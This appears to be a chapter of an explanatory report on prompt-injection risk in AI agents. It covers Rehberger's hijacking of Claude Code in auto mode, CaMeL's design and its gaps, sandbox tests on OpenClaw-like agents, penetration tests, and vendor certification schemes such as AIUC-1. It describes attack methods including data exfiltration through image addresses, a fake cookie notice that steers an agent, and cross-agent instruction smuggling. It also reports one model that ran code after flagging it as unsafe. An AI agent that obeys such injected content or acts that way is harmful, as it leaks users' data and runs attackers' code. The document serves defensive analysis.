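According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in late August that targeted attacks on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, in samples of five.

Rehberger tried three variants, so these percentages correspond to 10 or 11 successes in 15 runs. Five runs per variant are too few to pin down a rate, since three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He described the results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. The exact rate hardly matters for the claim that Anthropic had mitigated every attack, because even 15% would be a serious failure.

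Auto mode sometimes made things worse. Willison (2026) relayed that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. It also said, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". The Register, which also reported the finding, got no response from Anthropic, so the public has only Rehberger's version of the reply. If his version is accurate, the company did not dispute that the attacks worked.

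The reply fits Anthropic's own documents but is much harder to reconcile with Shihipar's talk of defeating the lethal trifecta. Even the August post, which promoted auto mode mainly with safety data, ended with a warning that the mode did not eliminate risk and that users should still review high-stakes changes. But the post did not repeat the March advice to use an isolated environment, even though the mode was about to reach many people who had never chosen it.

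### How both results can be true

Trajectory Labs ran a fixed collection of attacks, while Rehberger tailored his to the product. Trajectory Labs' zero successes did not rule out a different attack that would work most of the time. Pooling the two results would give about 11 successes in 735 attempts, or 1.5%, which is not the success rate of either kind of attack.

The attacks also differed in kind. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections, in which the attacker tries to make the model obey hidden instructions. Three days after first commenting on Rehberger's work, Willison accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. He called it a "confused environment attack". On that reading, Rehberger did not refute Anthropic's result on prompt injection. But Cat Wu's claim covered every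 attack, and running an attacker's program is just as bad for the user whichever category the attack belongs to.

The claim that auto mode is safer than approving requests out of habit still holds. It rests mainly on the study with 1,053 testers, and nothing in Rehberger's report suggests that people who approve almost every request would have stopped him. The claim is stronger for users who had already switched the checks off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with no permission checks, and that almost half of active terminal users had written rules letting some commands run without approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so it checks commands that would previously have run unseen.

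The evidence is much weaker for users who read each request carefully. The 13.6% figure is an average over testers, most of whom did not notice a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic published no comparison with attentive reviewers. Anthropic conceded in March that careful users might be worse off if they switched, and that concession still applies.

Taken literally, the claim that Anthropic had mitigated every attack was already false when the company published its evidence on 7 August. The classifier still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

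### A wider rollout without a public retest

The challenge did not slow the rollout. On 22 October, Anthropic added a note to its August post announcing that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic also said in the note that the data in the post covered only Claude Code. The company's July browser test had covered one other app, Claude Cowork.

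By late November, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code also started in auto mode by default on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Rehberger and Willison both recommend a sandbox with restricted network access, which limits the damage even when the classifier is wrong.

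Nobody seems to have published a retest of Rehberger's attacks on the product by early December. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so its results are weak evidence about the version that customers use. Gray Swan's September test of Opus 5 can't substitute for a retest either, because it included the probes but not auto mode's classifier.

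The product has since changed. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, and by late November the documentation described features that require version 2.1.302. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic may have closed the gaps that Rehberger found, or opened new ones, but customers have no published figures for the version they are using.

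## Claims that rest on enforced limits

The sandbox that Rehberger and Willison recommend for Claude Code is an enforced limit. Such limits change what a buyer can know about the product before anyone attacks it.

The claim "This process cannot reach the network" describes the software around the model, so an engineer can check it by reading the firewall rule and confirming that an attempt to open a connection from inside the process fails. A working block applies however a hostile email is worded, even if it is unlike any email in the test, because the firewall rule doesn't depend on the email's text. "The model will recognise malicious instructions", by contrast, is a prediction about how a model will respond to text that nobody has written yet, and a clean test result supports it only for attacks similar to those tested.

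Some protections look like enforced limits but depend on a model's behaviour. In auto mode, for example, a language model decides which commands to block. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and three similar agents. All four keep some security guidance in text files that the model reads as instructions. A line telling the model never to send files to strangers works only if the model follows it, and later text can override it.

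A claim about an enforced limit can deserve some belief before a red team tests it, if the limit covers every route to the harm in question and the buyer can check it. If only the vendor can see a firewall rule, for example, the buyer has to rely on the vendor's word. This is the usual situation if the AI Risk Quadrant's figure of 17% is roughly right.

### An email agent that cannot send anything

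Suppose an email agent can read its user's inbox and a shared drive. Anyone who knows the user's address can email text that the agent can read. The agent can also send email, and it displays its answers in a window that loads web images and shows links.

This agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the danger with an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward the user's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox.

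To stop an agent from sending data out, a vendor has to do more than delete its send function, because a web address can also carry data. The agent could put a stolen login code into the address of an image, and the window displaying its output would deliver the code to the attacker's server when it loaded the image. A link would do the same if the user clicked it. The vendor therefore also has to stop the window from loading outside images and showing links.

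| Harm | Once every route out is closed |
|---|---|
| Forwarding password reset messages to the attacker | Impossible |
| Sending the hostile email on to all the user's contacts | Impossible |
| Leaking a document through an image address | Impossible |
| Marking an urgent message as read and leaving it out of the summary | Still possible |
| Deleting messages | Still possible if the agent has a delete function |
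| Showing false payment details for a supplier | Still possible, and the user may then send the money |

The vendor could remove one of the other two ingredients instead. An agent with its own empty mailbox would have little to steal, but an attacker could still use it to send malicious email. Keeping out untrusted content is hardest for an email agent, since strangers can write to any inbox. Even if the agent read only messages from colleagues, those messages might forward or quote a stranger's text. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of data theft, and notes that the vendors usually fixed the flaw by closing the route through which data could leave.

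An assistant that cannot send email is also less useful. The vendor could let it email only addresses the user has approved, but an attacker might still get it to send a confidential file to the wrong approved person.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that lets an agent keep all three ingredients but controls how data moves between them. CaMeL builds on the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which pairs a planner model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text with a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

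Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with a user who wants to remind Bob about a meeting and says that Bob's address is in the latest email. In simplified form, the planner might write this program:

```
message = latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
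```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program before anyone has opened the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model looks for the address in the email. The interpreter stores its answer as a variable, and the planner never sees the contents.
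4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow email to known addresses and ask the user about any others.

If the latest email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the agent won't carry it out, because the program has no step that forwards anything. A cleverer attacker would leave the plan alone and give a false address for Bob. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design did not prevent this, and they added the tags and policies to stop it.

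The guarantee is easier to see in symbols. Let u be the user's request, t the tool descriptions and d the untrusted data. The planner produces a program P from u and t alone, and the interpreter then runs P on d:

P = planner(u, t), actions = P(d)

The attacker controls d but cannot influence the program P. Changing d can change the values P passes to its tools and which of its prewritten branches it takes, but it cannot add a tool call that P does not contain. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. It doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, so it holds however persuasive the email is.

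### What CaMeL does not guarantee

CaMeL cannot guarantee that the quarantined model's output is accurate. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, a hostile email can still cause the model to leave out an urgent message.

An attacker can also steer the agent into a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The agents' plans included a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to a site of the attacker's choice. Policies are little help here, because the same click may close a notice or open a malicious page.

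Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies require the user's approval too often, the user may start approving everything, as most Claude Code users did. Tool calls are also checked against the policies one at a time, which makes some rules hard to express. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a security agent must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. The paper's extension checks the whole plan before it runs.

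The guarantee can also disappear when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request, including the hostile instruction, as coming from its user. Every agent followed its own plan correctly, but the messaging agent's new plan also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

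Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. They tested the fix on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL independently, and zero with the fix. The guarantee is better evidence for the fix than the zero success rate, because the attacks were predetermined and never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

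### The cost in completed tasks

A CaMeL agent commits to a plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can add a step if a search result shows that the task needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches it has already written.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. With policies switched off, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the drop seems to be smaller with better planners.

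Enforcing policies can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5 when policies were off, but 18 with each model when they were on. Some of the tasks it no longer completed required the agent to act on the contents of a file, such as paying a bill, which a strict policy forbids. Every attack failed in the attacked runs that finished with policies on.

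*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on all of AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. This paper and Garby and colleagues' paper both promote a rival to CaMeL, and the researchers may have tuned CaMeL less carefully than their own systems. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extended CaMeL, also found a substantial loss before turning on any policies.

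Agents that use a screen lose even more performance. Foerster and colleagues report that their version kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, measured on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them when given five attempts at each, but only 31 on the first attempt. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the protected agent, since the unprotected agent might also have failed some of these tasks on a second run.

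Enforced limits give buyers protection that does not depend on the attacker using familiar wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that revised its text after each failure. On GPT-4o mini, an older model, five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attacker got past four of them, but not Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls by rule. *AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, as in "do whatever this email asks". Such a request permits almost anything, so a limit derived from it is weak.

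### How design claims fail

A sound design does not protect anyone if the vendor or the customer leaves it switched off. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and the three similar agents, mostly with default settings. Some attacks came from a person allowed to message the agent, and others from a malicious skill, an add-on that the user installs. Five of the attacks tested whether the agent could reach or change things that a sandbox should protect, such as stored passwords or its own program files. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table leaves out attacks that did not apply to an agent.

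| Agent | Successful attacks on things a sandbox should protect | Other successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| IronClaw | 1 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
| Nanobot | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| NemoClaw | 1 of 5 | 10 of 11 |

OpenClaw and Nanobot both leave their sandboxes off by default. The researchers turned Nanobot's on, as the project recommends, and it stopped all five attacks. Sandboxing was much less effective against other kinds of attack, such as getting the agent to message strangers or reveal one user's secrets to another. A vendor that truthfully advertises a sandbox may therefore have addressed only a small part of the problem.

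The main test used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. When Pirch and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw. The 11 that failed included all five aimed at its missing sandbox. The newer model seems to have refused many of the requests, and the researchers did not rework the attacks to get around its refusals. OpenClaw's design was no better, but a buyer who saw only the GPT-5.5 results could easily mistake the model's behaviour for an enforced limit.

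Developers can also build a limit that restricts less than they think. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM Research team's attacks on two proprietary agent products in 2025. One product, an assistant that fixes software bugs, could run only commands on an approved list. Ordinary software enforced the list, but some approved commands could start other programs, so the testers could run any code they liked on the vendor's servers. From there they could reach copies of other customers' code, because the surrounding container did not isolate the agent properly.

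The development team had also relied on its existing cloud security. The monitoring did not flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The team treated a user's request for help with a bug report as consent to anything the agent then did, even though an attacker could hide instructions in the report.

The second product let customers build their own agents and run code on the vendor's servers. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before using the agents for real work. The testers found unrestricted network access. They also found that stored data persisted between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read data left by another. In one test, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway.

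CaMeL's own software has gaps too. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter sometimes loses the record of where a value came from, for example when a program inserts untrusted text into a longer text. A policy that checks the tags would then treat the result as trusted. They built their own system with machine-checked proofs to rule out such mistakes, but even a proof covers only the software and the property described in it.

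Customers can undo a limit that the vendor built correctly. An email agent with no way to send data out gains one as soon as its user connects a chat service or a tool that fetches web pages. Willison points out that a vendor cannot protect people who combine tools from different sources in this way. Users can also allow more than they intended without any audit detecting it, because, as Eykholt and colleagues found with OpenClaw, permissions may apply at several levels with complicated rules about which takes precedence. A vendor that claims its agent cannot send data out should therefore specify which tools and settings the claim covers.

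Finally, an attack may need only actions that the agent is supposed to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email. Even if the sandbox blocks every other connection, an attacker can still get the agent to put confidential information into a plausible message. This doesn't break the sandbox, so the vendor's claim about it remains true.

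### What is left to test

Garby and colleagues' banking test shows how much red-teaming a design can save. It combined 16 user tasks with nine attacks to make 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that should never appear in the plan for the user's task, such as a bank transfer when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. CaMeL separates the plan from the data, so it should stop these attacks whatever the attacker writes. In the other 47 pairs, the plan could already contain the actions the attacker needed, so red-teamers would learn most by concentrating on these pairs.

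Even so, two attacks from the 97 supposedly safe pairs succeeded when the policies were off. In both, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, so the fixed plan already allowed every action an attacker could want. CaMeL worked as designed, and a reviewer who read only the design could easily have missed the problem.

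Testers of the email agent that cannot send anything should try to send data out of the finished product by every available route, and repeat this whenever the vendor adds a tool or changes the settings. They don't need to write thousands of hostile emails to find out whether one of them gets a password forwarded. They can use that time for adaptive attacks that produce false summaries, which no limit on sending can prevent.

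## Outside testing and certification

Vendors can pay outsiders to attack an agent, invite the public to try, or hire an auditor to examine the company's security practices. All three let a vendor say that someone independent has checked its product, but they differ in who pays, who chooses the scope, what access the testers get, who may publish the findings and when the result expires.

The table shows typical arrangements, though individual contracts vary. SOC 2 is an audit of a company's controls over its customers' data, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, issued by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

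| | Who pays | Who chooses the scope | What access testers get | Who may publish | When the result expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | The vendor | The vendor, by contract | Whatever the vendor grants, sometimes before release | Usually the vendor decides | No set date |
| Public competition | Sponsors, often including developers of the tested models | Organisers and sponsors | Simulated settings, often with the models' names hidden | The organisers | No set date |
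| Bug bounty | The vendor, for each report it accepts | The vendor, through its rules | The product as customers get it | The researcher, often after giving the vendor time for a fix | No set date |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute | Ordinary access, or more if the developer agrees | The institute | No set date |
| SOC 2 | The vendor | The vendor, within professional rules | Records and evidence about controls | The vendor shares the report with customers | Customers usually expect a new report each year |
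| ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor | The vendor and the certification body | Records and evidence about management | The vendor displays the certificate | Three years, with annual checks |
| AIUC-1 | The vendor | The vendor picks the product, and the standard sets the controls | The working product and internal evidence | The vendor displays the certificate and may share the report | 12 months, with tests at least every three months |

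### Commissioned tests

A vendor can hire an outside firm to attack a product before its release. Trail of Bits tested Comet about three months ahead, which gave Perplexity time to fix problems. The contract can also let the firm withhold its test scenarios so that the vendor can't prepare for them, as Trajectory Labs did with Anthropic.

The vendor usually controls what the public learns. Comet's users waited seven months for an account of the Trail of Bits audit, and HubSpot has published no results from PacketLabs' work on Breeze.

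The contract also determines what the firm checks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. Suppose a vendor runs 500 old attacks on its email agent and none succeeds. A confirmatory assessor could correctly report that the vendor ran all 500 and counted the results properly, but the agent might still obey the first email attack written specifically for it. After either kind of assessment, the vendor could advertise that outside experts had reviewed its security.

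AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest. A testing firm that embarrasses its client may not get the next contract. But the firm's reputation would also suffer if criminals easily broke a product it had just approved. This risk restrains the firm only if outsiders can find out which products it tested and what it concluded, so confidential reports weaken the main reason to trust a paid tester.

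### Competitions and bug bounties

Competitions attract far more attackers than a vendor could hire, and the organisers usually publish the results even when the sponsors' products do badly. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attacks succeeded at least once against even the sponsors' own models. The sponsors still influenced what participants could attack. The agents also ran without their vendors' filters, so customers cannot use the leaderboard to judge how secure a finished product is.

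A bug bounty covers the finished product, with its real tools and safeguards. The vendor offers a reward for reporting flaws and pays only if it accepts the report. This is a cheap way to find flaws, but it produces no attack success rate, because nobody counts the failed attempts. An unclaimed bounty may mean that the product is secure, or that skilled attackers could earn more elsewhere. If a vendor offers $100,000 for hijacking an inbox and nobody claims it for a year, that is therefore better evidence of security than an unclaimed $500 reward.

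The vendor also sets the rules for what counts as a flaw. Johann Rehberger says that when he reported his attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic told him the product was working as designed. A company can take that position in good faith and still leave customers exposed to the attack. Rehberger's findings reached customers because he published them himself. Brave likewise had no contract with Perplexity when it tested Comet, and it could tell the public that Perplexity's fix was incomplete. But independent researchers usually choose targets that will attract attention, so a little-known business agent may never get this scrutiny.

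### Government institutes

CAISI, which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute are government bodies that test AI agents without charging the vendor. They have mostly worked on attack methods and on models. When they developed much stronger attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI published the success rates and named the model. A paid tester might have needed the client's permission to do that.

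Both institutes also supported Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, and CAISI staff later helped analyse the Arena's results. This work gives other testers better attacks and a more realistic idea of what a determined attacker can do.

Buyers cannot get a verdict on a particular product from CAISI. Its Claude test used AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, not an agent on sale, and CAISI published the results about three months after Anthropic released that version of the model. In February 2026, CAISI started a programme on standards for agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme has three parts: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. None of these certifies products, so vendors who want a certificate have to go to private organisations.

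### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 examine

For a SOC 2 report, a vendor hires an accounting firm to examine its controls, the procedures and technical measures that protect customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. In *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an article from the security advisory firm IANS, Jeff Brown stresses that a Type II report covers only specific controls during a limited period and was never meant to guarantee security.

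Suppose the maker of an email agent orders a Type II report. The auditor might check that former employees lost their accounts promptly, that the company kept logs, and that someone reviewed who had access to the customer database. These controls make it harder for an intruder to break into the company's servers. But they don't protect against a hostile email that tells the agent to forward a password reset message, because the agent is allowed to read the inbox and the attacker doesn't need to log in. The auditor could find every control working without testing how the agent responds to such an email.

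ISO/IEC 42001 concerns AI, but it sets requirements for an organisation's management system, which covers its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. An auditor would check that the vendor had a process for identifying risks such as prompt injection and deciding what to do about them. A vendor could follow that process carefully, discover that three attacks in ten succeed, record the risk, assign it to a manager and plan improvements. This would be good management, but it would not by itself make the agent obey fewer attacks.

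Unlike newer schemes, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 subject the people who do the checking to outside supervision. The AICPA's rules bind SOC 2 auditors, and accredited bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A further standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), covers these bodies' impartiality, conflicts of interest and technical competence. But a buyer with good reason to trust the auditor may still learn nothing about prompt injection. This helps explain why Neelou and colleagues found almost no link between vendors' compliance certificates and most of their agents' defences.

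### AIUC-1 step by step

The company AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). It planned to combine a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance for the damage agents cause. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, compared the standard to SOC 2 and argued that AI agents need independent testers like the bodies that crash-test cars.

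The certification usually takes one to two months. The participants describe the order of some steps a little differently, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor and its assessors define which product the certificate will cover. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm to be accredited, suggests starting with the agents that have the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.
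2. The vendor gathers evidence about its controls, such as policies, technical documents and records of its own tests. AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the vendor close them.
3. AIUC attacks the working product. It looks for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and false statements, and the vendor fixes the weaknesses that AIUC finds.
4. An accredited audit firm evaluates the evidence and writes a report. The report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, as Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains.
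5. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. The certificate lasts 12 months, after which the vendor needs a new audit.

The audit firm may review only part of what a certification covers. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the firm audits operational controls, meaning governance, policies and processes. AIUC carries out the attacks on the agent.

AIUC reproduced the release of 15 July 2026, which has 51 requirements, in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. B001, the requirement that bears most directly on prompt injection, calls for a programme of adversarial testing. The vendor should list the kinds of attack it faces, arrange testing at least quarterly, keep secure records, and make someone responsible for fixing what the testers find. The tests may include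 red-teaming, prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls.

B001 is much closer to what a buyer wants to know than anything in SOC 2. But neither the requirement nor its controls specify a maximum attack success rate, how many tries the attacker gets, or whether the attacker must adapt to the product's defences. Two certified agents could therefore have faced attackers of very different strength. If AIUC checks the vendor's repairs in step 3 by rerunning the attacks that worked before, a clean result shows only that those attacks no longer work. New attacks, like the unseen ones that Apollo Research used on auto mode's classifier, would be a better check.

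Under requirement B006 of AIUC-1, vendors should also enforce limits on what an agent can reach, for example by allowing only approved services or dividing up the network. The standard lists a sandbox and human approval of sensitive actions only as measures a vendor "may" add, so a buyer who needs either cannot assume that a certified agent has it.

Changes between tests are another weak point. The standard calls for vendors to decide which changes need formal approval, including a change of model, and to test those changes internally before release. AIUC runs its own tests at least once a quarter. If a vendor switched to a new model the day after one of these tests, customers could use it for almost three months before AIUC attacked it. Quarterly testing is still far better than the annual cycle of SOC 2. In its submission, AIUC recommended that banks reassess an agent whenever its model,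 tools, permissions or instructions change significantly.

### Results that buyers can see

ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to get the AIUC-1 certificate. Limebear wrote for the company in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that its voice agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "demonstrating robustness for enterprise deployment". He explained that AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category, but gave none for ElevenLabs.

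The total is of little use without those rates. If the tests were split evenly, each category would have about 417. If all 417 prompt injection tests failed to hijack the agent and were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks would be about 0.7%. But ElevenLabs did not publish the split or the number of successes, and the tests were probably not independent. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) notes that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many versions of the same attack techniques. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits when buyers want more tests than AIUC provides, but its point about variants follows from how such libraries work.

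The public registries are even less informative. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, announced that certified companies could display the AIUC-1 mark in its registry of cloud and AI providers. For example, *STAR Registry Listing for Recraft* (2026) covers a company that makes an image-generation tool for designers. It gives buyers the version of the standard, the date and a general description of AIUC-1, but does not identify the certified product or include any test results.

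Some vendors provide more information to customers who ask. In August 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor added AIUC-1 to the certifications on its security page and offered its certificates and reports on request, according to ConductAtlas (2026). *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, which makes a customer service agent, advises buyers to ask for the full report because the certificate usually covers specific products and the standard changes every quarter. Customers with a purchasing department can follow this advice more easily than someone who signs up with a credit card.

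AIUC-1 may give vendors a reason to keep their results private. Under requirement B003, vendors should limit what they disclose about their systems to avoid helping attackers, and the examples of what to limit include performance metrics, model designs and system configurations. Withholding the text of a working attack is sensible, but the attack's success rate is the figure buyers most need, and it helps attackers much less.

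### The critics and AIUC's reply

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance schemes for years, argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that vendors have too much say over the scope of certification. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", he writes, so a vendor can decide which product to certify, with which tools and data. The maker of an email agent could certify a version that only reads and summarises mail, then sell most customers a version that is also connected to a chat service. The certificate would be genuine, but it would not cover the attacks most likely to steal customers' data.

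The vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms want repeat clients, and Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged trust in SOC reports. In AIUC-1, this problem mainly affects the review of documents, because the auditor does not run the test attacks. A lenient auditor might accept a poor incident plan but could not pass an agent that was hijacked in AIUC's tests.

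Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the agencies gave out inflated ratings. According to Schellman's description of the process, AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before testing them, so it is partly judging the results of its own advice.

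AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because the company loses money when agents it has certified cause harm. One founder, Rajiv Dattani, made the general argument in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. He said insurers do not want requirements so heavy that nobody buys a policy, but they do not want lax ones either, "because they're the ones paying". The founders' favourite precedents are the fire insurers of eighteenth-century Philadelphia, who developed building codes and inspected houses, and the insurers who funded safety tests of electrical goods.

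How far this answers Zeltser depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Let F be what AIUC earns by certifying an agent that a strict test would have rejected, q the added chance of an insurance claim, L the size of the claim and s the share of it that falls on AIUC. AIUC's expected gain from being lax is then:

gain = F − s × q × L

Suppose, for illustration, that the certificate earns AIUC $50,000 and the weak test adds a 5% chance of a $1 million claim. If AIUC pays the whole claim, its expected loss is $50,000, which cancels out what it gains by being lax. If it pays only a fifth, its expected loss is $10,000 and it comes out $40,000 ahead. If the vendor never buys the insurance, AIUC risks only its reputation.

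Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, states that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It says AIUC designs and prices the policies, while a partner company issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the claims are. If that is right, s is well below 1, and the partner has a stronger reason than AIUC to insist on strict testing. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory liability insurance because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments, but an intermediary paid by commission has less capital at stake.

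AIUC receives its fees at once, but claims may arrive years later, and a victim may never discover that a hidden instruction caused the loss. The incentive the founders describe is real but probably weak while the market is young and few certified agents have caused insured losses.

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and wrote that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could create "correlated false confidence". That risk applies to AIUC-1, because AIUC is the only organisation that runs its technical tests. If AIUC's attack library lacks an effective technique, every certified agent may be vulnerable to that technique at once.

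Zeltser advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Agents must undergo technical testing to keep the certificate, but Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure for agents that fail a retest, so it is unclear how long vendors have to fix problems or whether customers will be told.

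### The Delve affair

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company, in *Delve*, of helping hundreds of customers obtain audit reports that did not reflect real checks. The writer claimed to work for one of those customers and to have investigated with people from others. Because the writer is anonymous, readers cannot judge what interest the writer may have in the outcome.

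DeepDelver alleged that Delve supplied ready-made evidence for customers to accept with a click, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent nearly all its customers to a small group of firms that signed without checking. DeepDelver wrote that a customer could publish a complete "trust page" of security claims before doing any of the work, and that the page for the writer's own company listed a penetration test that nobody had carried out.

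The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of clients' reports. IANS reported that a comparison of the texts found nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical mistakes, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor's conclusion was the same and was missing the same word. Auditors use templates for standard passages, so shared wording does not prove fraud. It is more troubling if, as DeepDelver alleged, someone wrote the conclusions before the review period ended, because an auditor cannot know that a control will work for the next three months.

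Delve denied the accusations. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, that customers can choose their own auditors, that these independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, and that the allegedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. The allegations were still contested when IANS published its article on 31 March, and IANS discussed what the consequences would be if they were accurate.

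LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to language models from many providers, left Delve after suffering a security breach. A company can pass an honest audit and still be hacked, because the audit covers only certain controls over a certain period, so the breach does not show that LiteLLM's audit reports were false. Losing a customer also does not establish that Delve did anything wrong.

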